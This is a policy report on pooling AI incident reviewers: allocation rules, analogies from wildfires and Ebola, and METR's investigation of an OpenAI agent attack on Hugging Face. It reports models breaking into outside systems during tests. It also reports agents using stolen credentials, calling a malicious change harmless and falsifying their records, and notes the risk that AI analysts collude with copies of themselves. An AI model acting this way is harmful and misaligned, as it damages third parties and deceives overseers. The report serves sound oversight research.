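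States do not always accept the lead reviewer's conclusions. Ethiopia investigated the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that Boeing's flight-control software had contributed, but thought Ethiopia's draft report neglected the crew's performance. When Ethiopia released the final report without the board's latest comments, the board published them itself.

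An AI version of Annex 13 would have to settle which state leads an investigation. Under Annex 13, the manufacturer's government takes part but does not automatically control the investigation, which protects against favouritism. In AI, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. A state harmed by an American model would have the better claim to lead, but only the United States could force the developer to open its files. The two states might share the lead, with the harmed state choosing the questions and the developer's home state securing access, though this would work only if the home state wanted the questions answered.

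### A reserve of specialists with clearance

A government can vet outsiders in advance and call them up when an emergency begins. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes such a group for the United States, called the National AI Reserve Corps. Most American specialists in AI security work outside the federal government, and hiring them usually takes months. Members of the corps would come from industry, universities and nonprofits, and would already hold clearances. The government would presumably pay them while they were on duty, and they would report to the agency that called them.

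The institute also recommends that agencies sign contracts in advance that they can activate at once, and that they get wider powers to borrow people from private companies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, but not from an ordinary AI company.

A reserve removes vetting and paperwork from the first days of an emergency more directly than any other way of bringing in outsiders. But it doesn't create any specialists. If a reservist is one of the six METR researchers at Anthropic, calling her up takes a reviewer away from Anthropic. If she works for a developer, she may have to investigate her employer or its competitor. A list of 100 names could include only a handful of people who are available and free of conflicts. A government would find out how many by holding a practice call-out once a year and counting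 who could start within two days.

### Separate in-house teams

A client with its own team does not have to ask anyone for reviewers. It employs them, receives their report and decides whether to publish it. Such a team can work quickly. On July 23 Anthropic began checking 141,006 test runs for unauthorised internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found all three incidents. An outside team would have needed longer just to get the records. But Anthropic was judging itself when it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend). METR might agree, which would give readers better reason to believe it.

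Government teams can have powers that private reviewers lack. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and fine it for giving false answers. The Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, published by KIRO 7.

The main drawback of separate teams is idle time. They also recruit from the same small field, so a new government team may take some of its staff from METR. Large states and developers can probably still justify a small team of their own to handle the first days of an incident and check outside reviewers' work.

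### Legal obstacles

Security clearance can delay any arrangement that brings outsiders into government. Intelligence agencies may know how attackers used a model but can't share this with an unvetted reviewer. One country's clearance is not automatically valid in another, so a reviewer who serves four governments may need four clearances, or the governments may need to agree to recognise each other's. Governments can reduce the problem by having reviewers without clearance examine the model and officials with clearance then add the classified facts.

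Confidentiality rules limit what reviewers can carry from one case to the next. On the EU panel, only the rapporteur and the two contributors can see a developer's documents, for a limited time and a stated purpose. An expert who learns from those documents that a common safeguard fails could not simply warn another developer that uses it. The rules therefore remove part of the benefit of sharing reviewers, but developers would disclose fewer documents without them.

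Liability is harder to settle in advance. A reviewer who reruns a dangerous model to reproduce an incident might let it attack someone again, or might clear a model that later does harm. A state will usually pay claims against its own employees, but one large claim could bankrupt a nonprofit. The client can promise to cover such claims, though it will then want more say in how the reviewer works.

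Employment law causes smaller problems that still add days of delay. EU panel members serve in a personal capacity and cannot send a colleague instead, so an expert's regular employer has to release that particular person. A reviewer who works inside a company abroad may need a work permit. When one institute lends a reviewer to another for a long period, the two must establish which country's rules on pay, working hours and insurance apply. They could settle all this in a standard agreement before any incident.

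Governments may also refuse another state's experts altogether, for fear that they will pass secrets home. This happens even in nuclear inspection, which is backed by a treaty. In 2023 Iran barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors. The EU has a milder restriction, which requires at least four-fifths of the experts on its panel to be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. That leaves at most 12 places for people from other countries, who already hold 11 of them, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, so the panel has almost no room to add American or British specialists. A shared pool can reduce refusals if clients approve a list of named reviewers in advance and can then object only for a stated reason.

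### How one pool can repeat one mistake

If every client uses the same reviewers, a flaw in the reviewers' methods affects every client. Something like this happened in 2026 at Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers under separate agreements. Models from four of its clients broke into real organisations during its tests.

Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular for giving Meta's model internet access, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Google's case came to light later. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a press report that Google had confirmed break-ins by its Gemini model at three companies in May, in a test run by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository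 in the other two.

Both companies' cases involved the same contractor, a test in which the model reached the open internet, and unauthorised entry to an outsider's system. Meta identified a misconfiguration as the cause of its case. The facts Google confirmed do not show that the same misconfiguration gave Gemini internet access, so it would be premature to attribute both cases to one fault.

The evidence for a shared fault is stronger for the other two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic traced its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular that left internet access open, although the model's instructions said there was none. The Record reports that OpenAI also described a misconfiguration by Irregular. At both companies, a model attacked a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problems the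 company found to one of its most sophisticated sets of tests. The company adds that it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular denied that the events amounted to a "sandbox escape".

Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until Anthropic searched its own records in July. Anthropic ran that search only because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. A client that relied entirely on the shared tester would have had no separate check.

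A reviewer's wrong conclusion would be harder to notice than a break-in, because there would be no intruder in its systems for outsiders to find. Suppose that four developers' models share a hidden fault, and that each review method has a 10% chance of being unable to detect it. If one team uses one method on all four models, there is a 10% chance that nobody learns of the fault. With two unrelated methods, each used on two models, the chance falls to 1%, and with four it falls to 0.01%. Reviewers miss the fault in an average of 0.4 models in every case, but with a single method they miss it in either all four or none. The benefit of using several methods would be smaller in practice, because real reviewers read the same research and use similar tools.

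Clients can get most of the gain while still sharing reviewers, because it comes from the second method. They could share one main pool and pay a group with different tools to repeat a sample of its reviews. The international network's guidance slightly conflicts with this approach, since methods that make results comparable can also spread an error.

Sharing helps once someone finds the mistake, because one correction can then protect every client. Outsiders still need to be able to check the correction. Irregular has promised a paper on safe testing and says no problems remain, but one critic of its account told The Record, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

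### Matching the arrangement to the client

Few clients should rely on one arrangement for everything. The table lists a sensible arrangement to start with in each situation and the condition most likely to decide whether it works.

| Circumstance | Arrangement to start with | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Small EU state with no institute, enforcing the AI Act against a local company | EU scientific panel | The case can wait several weeks |
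| Small EU state worried about a frontier model | Request to the AI Office | The AI Office answers well before its four-month limit |
| Small state outside the EU with no institute | Lead reviewer from another state | A right to see the evidence, ask questions and attach a dissent |
| Several governments with the same question about one model | Lead reviewer, with a second team using another method | Agreement beforehand on who leads |
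| Institute that lacks one rare skill | Loan from another institute | The lender cannot recall the person without notice |
| Large state facing a national security emergency | In-house team, backed by a reserve | Reservists hold clearances and can leave their jobs at once |
| Developer that needs basic facts within days | In-house team, followed by an independent body | The developer preserves all its records for the outsiders |
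| Developer with two rivals in the pool | Independent body under separate agreements | Different reviewers for each rival, and a ban on passing secrets between them |
| Several developers that already use one contractor | The same contractor, with another group repeating a sample | The second group uses its own tools and test environment |

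## Deciding who is served first when incidents coincide

Whichever arrangement clients choose, they will sometimes need more reviewers than the pool has. There seems to be no published rule for deciding before an emergency who gets AI reviewers first, though some reviewing body may have one in its contracts. The EU scientific panel's test of spare capacity and other states' needs comes closest, but a state could not use it to work out whether its own urgent request would come before another state's.

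### Seven rules applied to one shortage

Suppose a pool has 12 reviewers who can each spare ten working days, which makes 120 reviewer-days. Three requests arrive on the same morning, in this order:

- A is a developer that needs 80 reviewer-days. Its agent broke into another company's computers before staff shut it down, so the incident is moderately severe.
- B is a developer that needs 60. Its agent is still active outside the company's control, so the incident is severe and continuing.
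- C is a government that needs 40. It has found unexplained activity by an AI agent in a public agency's network, and it has no experts who could tell how serious this is.

The requests total 180 reviewer-days, 60 more than the pool has. The table shows how seven common rules would divide the 120 available days, and what happens if reviewers briefly visit each client before ranking them.

| Rule | A gets (needs 80) | B gets (needs 60) | C gets (needs 40) | Complete reviews |
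|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80 | 40 | 0 | A |
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 | C |
| Shares in proportion to the request | 53 | 40 | 27 | None |
| Severity first, with unknown severity last | 60 | 60 | 0 | B |
| Guaranteed quota of 30 days for each of four clients | 30 | 30 | 30 | None |
| Payment, if A offers most and C can't pay | 80 | 40 | 0 | A |
| Clients without experts first, then order of arrival | 80 | 0 | 40 | A and C |
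| Scoping visits, then severity | 20 | 60 | 40 | B and C |

First come, first served would give the fullest advice on the incident that is already over. B's reviewers could probably establish what the agent did, but might run out of time before judging whether the planned fix would stop it. C's government would have to decide without advice whether to shut down its network. Clients would also learn to ask for help before they knew whether they needed it, and large developers would usually be first because they have staff watching for trouble. Still, nobody would have to judge severity, and clients would have a reason to report incidents early, which is useful to a pool.

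Under equal shares, no client can gain by exaggerating how many days it needs. If A asked for 200 days, it would still get 40. A client could cheat only by presenting one incident as two. The weakness is that a small request gets a full review and large ones do not, however dangerous the incidents are.

Proportional shares leave each client with only two-thirds of a review, despite seeming fair. They also encourage clients to inflate their requests. If B asks for 120 days instead of 60, the total rises to 240 and every client gets half of what it asked for. B gets the 60 days it needs, while A falls to 40 and C to 20. If A and C also double their requests, everyone is back at two-thirds of their real needs, and the people running the pool can no longer tell what those needs are.

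Three partial reviews are better than two complete ones if reviewers learn most of what matters in the first few days, but worse if the most useful finding, such as whether a fix works, comes at the end. Incident reviews probably produce useful findings at both stages, which is a reason to look briefly at every incident and then complete the reviews of the most important ones.

Ranking by severity is difficult here because C's severity is unknown. If the pool puts unknown cases last, C gets nothing. If it treats them as severe, C gets all 40 days and A gets only 20. Ranking by severity also gives clients that want reviewers a reason to exaggerate an incident, and developers that fear bad publicity a reason to play it down.

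A guaranteed quota may persuade a client to join the pool, because the client knows what it will get in an emergency. But in the example, a fourth client has no incident, and its 30 days go unused while none of the others gets a complete review. Clients with quotas also tend to find uses for days that would otherwise expire.

Letting clients pay for priority raises money for hiring, but it can't add experienced investigators within a week, so in an emergency it mostly moves reviewers from one client to another. A firm about to launch a product might outbid other clients for that reason alone.

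Serving clients without their own experts first sends reviewers where they help most, since a client like C has nobody else to ask. As the main rule, though, it could discourage governments from training their own people. In the example, it also leaves B's agent active and unexamined while the pool completes two reviews and uses every available day. The pool would look successful if it reported only its completed reviews and how busy its staff were. Lack of experts works better as a tiebreaker between equally severe cases.

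C's severity is unknown, but reviewers can establish it with a scoping visit, a short first look at how serious an incident is and how much review it needs. Suppose each visit takes 5 reviewer-days, and reviewers find that the agent in C's network has copied passwords for other public systems. B then gets its 60 days, C its 40 and A the remaining 20, including the days spent on the visits. B and C get complete advice, while A gets the basic facts and has to rely on its own staff for the rest until reviewers are free again.

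If C's agent turned out to be harmless, the reviewers would leave after five days and A would get 55 days. The visits therefore take little time away from the full reviews, provided that the people who make them stay on for the full review. If other reviewers had to start again, the visits would take 15 days, and A would get only 5 more days after its own visit. The time spent on visits also grows with the number of requests. Ten visits would take 50 of the 120 days, so in a common-cause incident it makes more sense to visit two or three clients and check whether the others have the same problem.

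### How other fields rank simultaneous requests

American wildfire agencies have some of the most detailed rules for setting priorities. Local offices use their own crews first, then request more through a regional centre and then a national one. When regions compete for crews, a committee called the National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group sets priorities and can move crews between regions. The National Interagency Fire Center's *National Interagency Standards for Resource Mobilization* (2026) put human life first. The committee must then consider communities and natural resources, the ability to attack new fires early, cost, the agencies' own objectives and requests from the national disaster system, but the rules do not weight these factors.

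The committee takes more control as crews become scarce. It sets a national preparedness level from 1 to 5, based mainly on how many resources are available. At level 3 it begins assigning the most capable crews itself, at level 4 it assigns all crews, and at level 5 it may manage every firefighting resource in the country. The *Daily Ops Briefing* (2026) from FEMA, the US disaster agency, describes level 4 as 60% of national resources committed and level 5 as 80%. The Fire Center's own descriptions give no percentages, so officials seem to use judgement.

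Three of the smaller rules would suit AI reviewers well:

- Each area decides in advance how many crews it must keep for new fires at home. Other areas can't call on these, though the national committee can still move the scarcest resources.
- The committee can place crews on a ready reserve while they are working on a fire. They must be able to leave for another one in under two hours.
- The national centre tells a region within 48 hours if it can't fill a request, so that the region can look elsewhere.

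The *Standards* are good evidence that agencies can agree beforehand on who will rank their requests. They contain rules but no results, so they do not show whether the rankings were right.

Cyberattacks are closer to AI incidents. Under the European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, a reserve of private security companies helps member states, EU institutions and some associated countries respond to serious attacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reserve, which has a budget of €36 million (ENISA, *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). Applicants must describe the likely harm, any risk to other countries, the help they need and what they have already done. Member states and EU institutions must get an answer within 48 hours.

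If requests compete, ENISA and the Commission consider:

- the scale and severity of the attack
- whether it affects an essential service
- the possible effect on the applicant
- the risk that it will spread across borders
- the applicant's own efforts to respond

If two requests are equal on these points, a member state's comes first. The European Union has not published weights for the criteria in the Act, which leaves officials a lot of freedom. The requirement that applicants first take all appropriate measures themselves should discourage them from neglecting their own defences. If applied strictly to AI reviews, the requirement would disadvantage a client like C, which has nobody who could take those measures.

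The reserve avoids some of the waste of guaranteed quotas because clients can convert unused expert days into training and other preparation. It also shows why outsiders should settle their membership early. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, must authorise help for a non-EU country before the country can receive it, and each authorisation lasts at most a year. Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* reports that Moldova was the only non-EU country that had received help when the Commission proposed to admit Ukraine. Digital Watch's *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine* reports that the Council has since approved Ukraine.

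Outsiders can't yet judge how well the EU ranks requests, because ENISA declined to tell Agence Europe which services it had provided or to whom. The Commission must evaluate the reserve by February 5, 2027, including how long it takes on average to answer requests and to deploy help.

### What went wrong in the Ebola epidemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) has more experience of lending scarce specialists across borders than any of these bodies. Its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) dates from 2000, when responses to outbreaks were sometimes chaotic (Mackenzie, Drury and colleagues, *The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, 2014). According to Salmon and Effler's *Twenty-four years of response* (2025), a country decides with WHO what help it needs, WHO sends the request to more than 310 partner institutions, and the partners offer people. The partners keep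 paying them and arrange cover for their normal jobs. By the end of 2024, the network had sent 3,635 experts to 184 operations, for about 33 days each on average.

This procedure matches experts to requests, but it doesn't rank countries that ask at the same time. WHO ranks emergencies in a separate process, giving each one a grade that determines how much support it gets. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) examines this grading during the West African Ebola outbreak. In March 2014, when 79 people had died in Guinea, officials recommended grade 2, which meant moderate consequences for public health.

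WHO sent most of its experts where it knew of the most cases. By May 5, it had deployed 112 experts, including 87 to Guinea, 20 to Liberia and one to Sierra Leone (WHO, 2015). Sierra Leone had no confirmed cases then, so the division was reasonable on the available evidence. Later that month, Sierra Leone reported its first 16 cases, and the number more than doubled within days.

Meanwhile, reported cases in Guinea were falling, and by mid-May WHO and its partners had wound down the GOARN operation. David Heymann, who had helped design the network, told Honigsbaum that GOARN normally stays for 42 days to be sure an outbreak is over. The reported case numbers were misleading because many sick people were avoiding the treatment centres and the Guinean government was reluctant to count suspected cases. A senior WHO specialist complained in July that the government was announcing only confirmed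 cases to reassure foreigners working in mining.

Doctors from Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, had noticed a warning sign in southern Guinea. Few patients were arriving, and those who came were close to death. If the outbreak had been ending, the doctors would have expected many suspected Ebola cases and few confirmed ones. By the last week of July, the three countries were reporting more than 250 cases a week.

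WHO says it raised Ebola to its highest grade soon after June 27, while Honigsbaum dates the change to late July. Declaring an international emergency was a separate step, which WHO delayed partly because officials feared the affected countries would see it as hostile. A pool of AI safety reviewers could similarly delay giving an incident a high severity rating if the rating might move a developer's share price or bring in a regulator. The pool could reduce that pressure by keeping the rating it uses to assign reviewers confidential and leaving any public warning to a separate decision.

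The late response needed far more people. GOARN eventually deployed over 900 experts, according to *Infection prevention and control of the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, 2014–2015*. *CDC's Response to the 2014–2016 Ebola Epidemic* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent about 1,450 people, 455 of them more than once. Better ranking might not have prevented this, because local distrust and weak health systems also helped the disease spread. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) notes that WHO was also dealing with polio, bird flu and Middle East respiratory syndrome that year. The panel still recommended that WHO get better at identifying health risks independently.

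Sierra Leone, which resembles client C, is the important case for an AI pool. Nobody knew how serious its situation was, and almost no one was sent there because places were ranked by known harm. A pool that reserves a few reviewer-days for clients whose incidents are of unknown severity is more likely to notice such a case in time.

GOARN's later record also suggests that lending staff becomes harder when every lender has an emergency of its own. The network sent 78 missions to or within WHO's Western Pacific region for SARS in 2003. For COVID-19, a far larger emergency, it sent 89 missions in more than three years, according to *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Closed borders partly explain this, and partners probably also needed their own staff at home.

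The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar network for radiation emergencies. Under a 1986 convention, a state asks the agency or other states for help, and each state asked decides whether it can help. States register their specialists and equipment with the agency beforehand, and the state that receives help normally directs the work on its territory. The convention has no rule for ranking simultaneous requests. Most requests have followed isolated accidents, often involving lost or damaged radiation sources, so they offer little evidence of what would happen if several states asked at once.

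### Where the comparison with AI fails

The severity of an AI incident is much harder to judge from outside than that of a fire, because most of the evidence is on the computers of the company under review. A fire is visible from the air, and the landowner can't hide it. Guinea's incomplete Ebola figures are a closer parallel.

Wildfire agencies have also given their committee written authority to move crews. No one has similar authority over METR, Apollo or the UK institute, or over the developers that would have to give them access. An AI reviewer pool would depend on voluntary help, as GOARN and the IAEA do, and its rule would bind only those who had agreed to it.

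Fire crews can replace one another fairly easily, and there are enough fires every year for the agencies to learn which rules work. But AI reviewers differ in their skills, conflicts of interest and access, and a pool may handle only a few serious incidents a year.

AI review is easier than firefighting in one respect, because one investigation can sometimes serve several clients. If the agent in C's network is a copy of B's, reviewers at B may learn much of what C needs, and C might need 10 days instead of 40.

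### Disputes that the rule has to settle

When a client holds the evidence about its own incident, it should not rank the severity alone, and neither should a reviewer who works for one of the clients. A duty officer with no ties to any client could rank the incidents provisionally from the written requests, and two or three people who had seen the results of the scoping visits could then make the final ranking. They should also ask victims and other outsiders for evidence. Hugging Face, for example, could examine its own systems without OpenAI's permission.

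If a developer withholds evidence, the pool's response should depend on who requested the review. A developer that requested it and then withholds its logs should move down the list. Otherwise, clients would learn to exaggerate incidents and hide the evidence that would expose the exaggeration. But if a government requested the review, moving the case down would reward the developer for secrecy, so the pool should assume the worst severity that the known facts allow.

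Inflated requests are easier to control. The reviewers who make the scoping visit can estimate the days needed, and the pool can use their figure instead of the client's. The pool would also soon notice from its records of past reviews if a client always asks for twice the days it needs.

Deciding when to recall a team from an unfinished review is harder. The pool should base the decision on the days that remain, since it can't recover those already spent. Suppose A had arrived earlier, and reviewers had spent 20 of its 80 days when B and C asked for help. Recalling the team would leave 100 days, enough for complete reviews of both B and C. But if they had already spent 70 days on A, a recall would leave A's review without conclusions and give B 50 days, only ten more than if the team finished A first. Finishing A would probably be better, unless B's agent was causing more harm every hour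 and the pool had nobody else to send.

The wildfire agencies' ready reserve suggests a way to make recalls less damaging. The pool can tell some clients at the start that it may interrupt their reviews, and ask the reviewers assigned to them to keep notes that would let a colleague take over the work. When the pool recalls the others, one reviewer could stay to preserve the evidence and answer questions.

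A host government may also keep its own experts at home. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that the US government's capable AI teams are often small and overextended, so in a national emergency Washington would be unlikely to lend them. Suppose three of the 12 reviewers work for a government that keeps them. The pool would have 90 days left. After scoping visits, B would get 60 of those days, C 25 and A only the 5 days of its visit. Governments can't credibly promise never to do this, but they can follow the wildfire agencies and say in advance how many people they will keep, so that the pool can leave those people out when it counts its reviewers.

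Clients that lose out will want to appeal, and letting them do so makes mistakes less likely and the ranking easier to accept. But stopping work during an appeal would hurt the client with the most urgent case. A sensible rule would allow one appeal within 12 hours, if the rankers overlooked a fact or one of them had a conflict of interest. Someone who took no part in the ranking would decide the appeal while reviewers kept working. A client whose situation later got worse could make a new request.

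### A procedure for the first 72 hours

The following procedure gives every client an equally short scoping visit, then allocates the remaining days by severity. It depends on clients signing agreements before any emergency on access, confidentiality, recalls and the number of experts each government will keep. Without these agreements, reviewers could spend the whole 72 hours waiting for permission to start.

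1. In the first 4 hours, the duty officer records each request on the same short form. It covers what happened, whether the harm is continuing, who could be affected, what help the client already has and what evidence it will provide. Each client must preserve its records from this point.
2. By hour 12, the duty officer checks whether any requests concern the same event or model, and makes a provisional ranking. The pool stops routine work and tells any client it certainly can't help, so that the client can look elsewhere.
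3. By hour 24, the pool has checked its reviewers for conflicts of interest, and the clients have opened their systems to them. In the example, six reviewers go to B, where the harm is continuing, and three each go to A and C. B's team begins a full review, and its first 5 reviewer-days serve as the scoping visit.
4. By hour 56, the teams at A and C have finished their visits, which take three people just under two working days. Each team writes one page on what it knows, what it doesn't know, whether the danger is growing and how many more days it needs.
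5. By hour 60, the rankers put the incidents in order. They consider danger to life first, then whether harm is continuing or could spread, and then its scale. If two cases are equal, the client without its own experts comes first. The pool completes the highest-ranked reviews it can and gives what is left to the next client, and the rankers send every client their reasons in writing.
6. By hour 72, someone outside the ranking has decided any appeals, and each client has a first written note from its reviewers. A's note says plainly that the review will stop after 15 more reviewer-days and lists the questions that will remain open.

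Later requests go to the reviewers at A, who make the next scoping visit because their case ranks lowest. The rankers meet again after each visit, and at least every three days, since a case that looked contained may turn out not to be.

The people involved should practise setting priorities before real incidents coincide. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends regular exercises that bring together government, companies and nonprofits. An exercise for a reviewer pool could use three invented requests, one of which understates the severity of the incident, and test whether the scoping team discovers this within two days.

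## Keeping a review deep enough when time is short

A client that ranks low in an emergency may get only part of the review it needs. In the example above, developer A needs 80 reviewer-days and gets 20. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in also had about 20 reviewer-days on OpenAI's premises. Its account is the best record so far of how much a few reviewers can learn in so little time.

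### How the Hugging Face investigation worked

In its proposal for incident investigations, published on July 28, 2026, METR also asked developers to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

The next day, METR agreed terms with OpenAI for an investigation of the break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they did and found. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The team had seven questions to answer:

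- which models took part, and whether OpenAI also used them for other work
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test they were taking contributed to the misbehaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions in METR's proposal, but the agreement left out three others: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the likely effect of OpenAI's planned fixes. A government deciding whether OpenAI could safely run such tests again would probably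 have cared most about the excluded questions.

The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from July 7 or later. OpenAI's own account starts in May and continues past July 13.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which the team could not run. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and cut off its own researchers' access too. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask staff for data. It interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

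OpenAI had planned only the first of the team's three visits, and the findings changed a lot with each return visit. A transcript here is the record of one agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Evidence | What the team learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts at first and about 285 by the end, plus the agents' messages to each other | Too little for confident conclusions, partly because the full set of messages arrived late on the last day |
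| August 5–6 | The same 285 transcripts | Roughly when the agents acted, what kinds of message they sent and how they reasoned about ethical limits |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | Who wrote and read which messages, how the agents' joint projects developed, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

After the first visit, the team told OpenAI what further data it would need to be sure of seeing all the relevant activity. It also offered to go ahead without the data if the report described what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

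During the second visit, the team searched its transcripts for the senders of 15 messages about the attack and found only three. OpenAI repeated this test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a larger set of transcripts and invited the team back. The team traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that had sent them, and estimated that it now had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board they had used.

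If the team had published after its second visit, it would have missed the falsified records and misread many of the messages. The team had thought a word in the messages referred to a project phase, but on the third visit it learned that the word was the name of an agent organising much of the work.

All three visits lasted about two days, so the third produced better results at least partly because the reviewers had better evidence. To keep reviews deep, a pool should therefore settle access to data before it sends people. If a developer needs a week to collect its records, reviewers who arrive on the first day will spend scarce time on a sample that may mislead them.

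### How much three people could read

The team had 18 reviewer-days on site, so 1,300 transcripts come to about 72 per reviewer-day. That average understates the load, because the team had the larger set only on its third visit. It redid most of its analysis during that two-day visit, with about 217 transcripts per reviewer-day.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take about 16,000 reviewer-days.

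The 18 days count only work at OpenAI's offices. The team sent OpenAI six versions of its report between August 1 and August 21, and published on August 26. If all three people worked full-time from the agreement to publication, the investigation took about 60 reviewer-days. A figure nearer 60 than 18 is a better estimate of how long a team will be busy, since reviewers who are rewriting a report can't easily start another case.

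### What the AI analysts got wrong

The team gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released. These agents, many of which directed further agents, searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. They rated each example for importance and wrote up the patterns they found. The three humans then read the summaries, some of the messages and selected parts of the transcripts.

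This used about $400,000 of free credit, or about $22,000 for each reviewer-day on site. Someone on the highest salary METR advertised that summer would earn about $2,000 a day. A pool that plans to work this way will need a large computing budget, and clients should agree before an emergency who pays for it.

About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the team was relying on the model to judge the conduct of other copies of itself.

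Some of the analysts' mistakes were ordinary. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records.

Poor judgement was harder to catch. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as harmless. The AI analyst that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents had approved it.

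Wijk told a reporter that the AI analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as writing that the analysts' work often lacked key details and was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

Wijk and colleagues did not catch an analyst lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they judged that no one could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, and the arithmetic above supports that judgment.

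### Whether AI help relieves the shortage of reviewers

AI relieves the shortage of readers, but someone still has to check what the analysts write. In this case, the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which soon overloaded the checkers. For three of the twelve searches, the team had no time to read and use much of the analysis from its final visit.

Suppose it takes a person half an hour to check one finding against the transcripts. In 18 eight-hour reviewer-days, the team could check at most 288 findings, even if it did nothing else. Ten times as much computing would produce more findings, but the team could still check no more than 288 of them.

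How much AI helps depends on whether reviewers can test its work easily. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the team used AI to build a method for estimating it. The team then tested the method on about 139,000 actions whose times it knew. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the correct times of 20 actions, which broadly agreed with the team's estimates. The method was less reliable where known times were sparse, and its worst estimate was off by nine hours, but the team could report its accuracy.

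Questions about motives and deception are harder because reviewers have no list of right answers. The result can even depend on how broadly the behavior is defined. An AI search using a narrow definition found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their records, while earlier searches with looser definitions put the figure at around 50%.

Reviewers can still test a sample. If they check 60 randomly chosen findings and all are correct, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of the rest is wrong. At half an hour each, the checks take nearly four reviewer-days, or about a fifth of the time the team had on site. They would not reveal what the analysts had missed, so people also need to read some raw transcripts first and see whether the AI finds the same episodes. If it finds only 15 of the 20 that people found, it is probably missing about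 a quarter of all such episodes.

A second AI model could do some of the checking, but it would help most if it came from another developer. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether the team could have used Anthropic's models or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI might well refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers would avoid that problem, though the model might be less capable.

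AI shifts much of a pool's shortage from people who read the source material to people who check AI summaries against it. This may be an improvement, because checking a summary is closer to an auditor's work than to designing an AI experiment, so a pool might be able to train people who lack the rare mix of skills METR looks for. They would need some help from specialists, because the agents wrote to each other in dense abbreviations that even the investigators sometimes couldn't interpret.

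### The dispute over whether it was a real investigation

When METR announced the report on LessWrong in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, several commenters argued that the team had been far too small and its questions too narrow. One complained that the team had not examined the other times agents took over parts of OpenAI's systems. The same commenter thought using AI analysts might be tolerable now but would fail completely if the models really were plotting together, since the analysts could join in.

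Another reader objected that the agents had begun to coordinate before the agreed period. This reader thought the team should have asked for the earlier records and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused. A third thought nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public material from it and refuse to invite the team back.

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) raised similar questions about the scope and the missing model, and asked why OpenAI had not kept about 10% of the agents' logs. It cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way.

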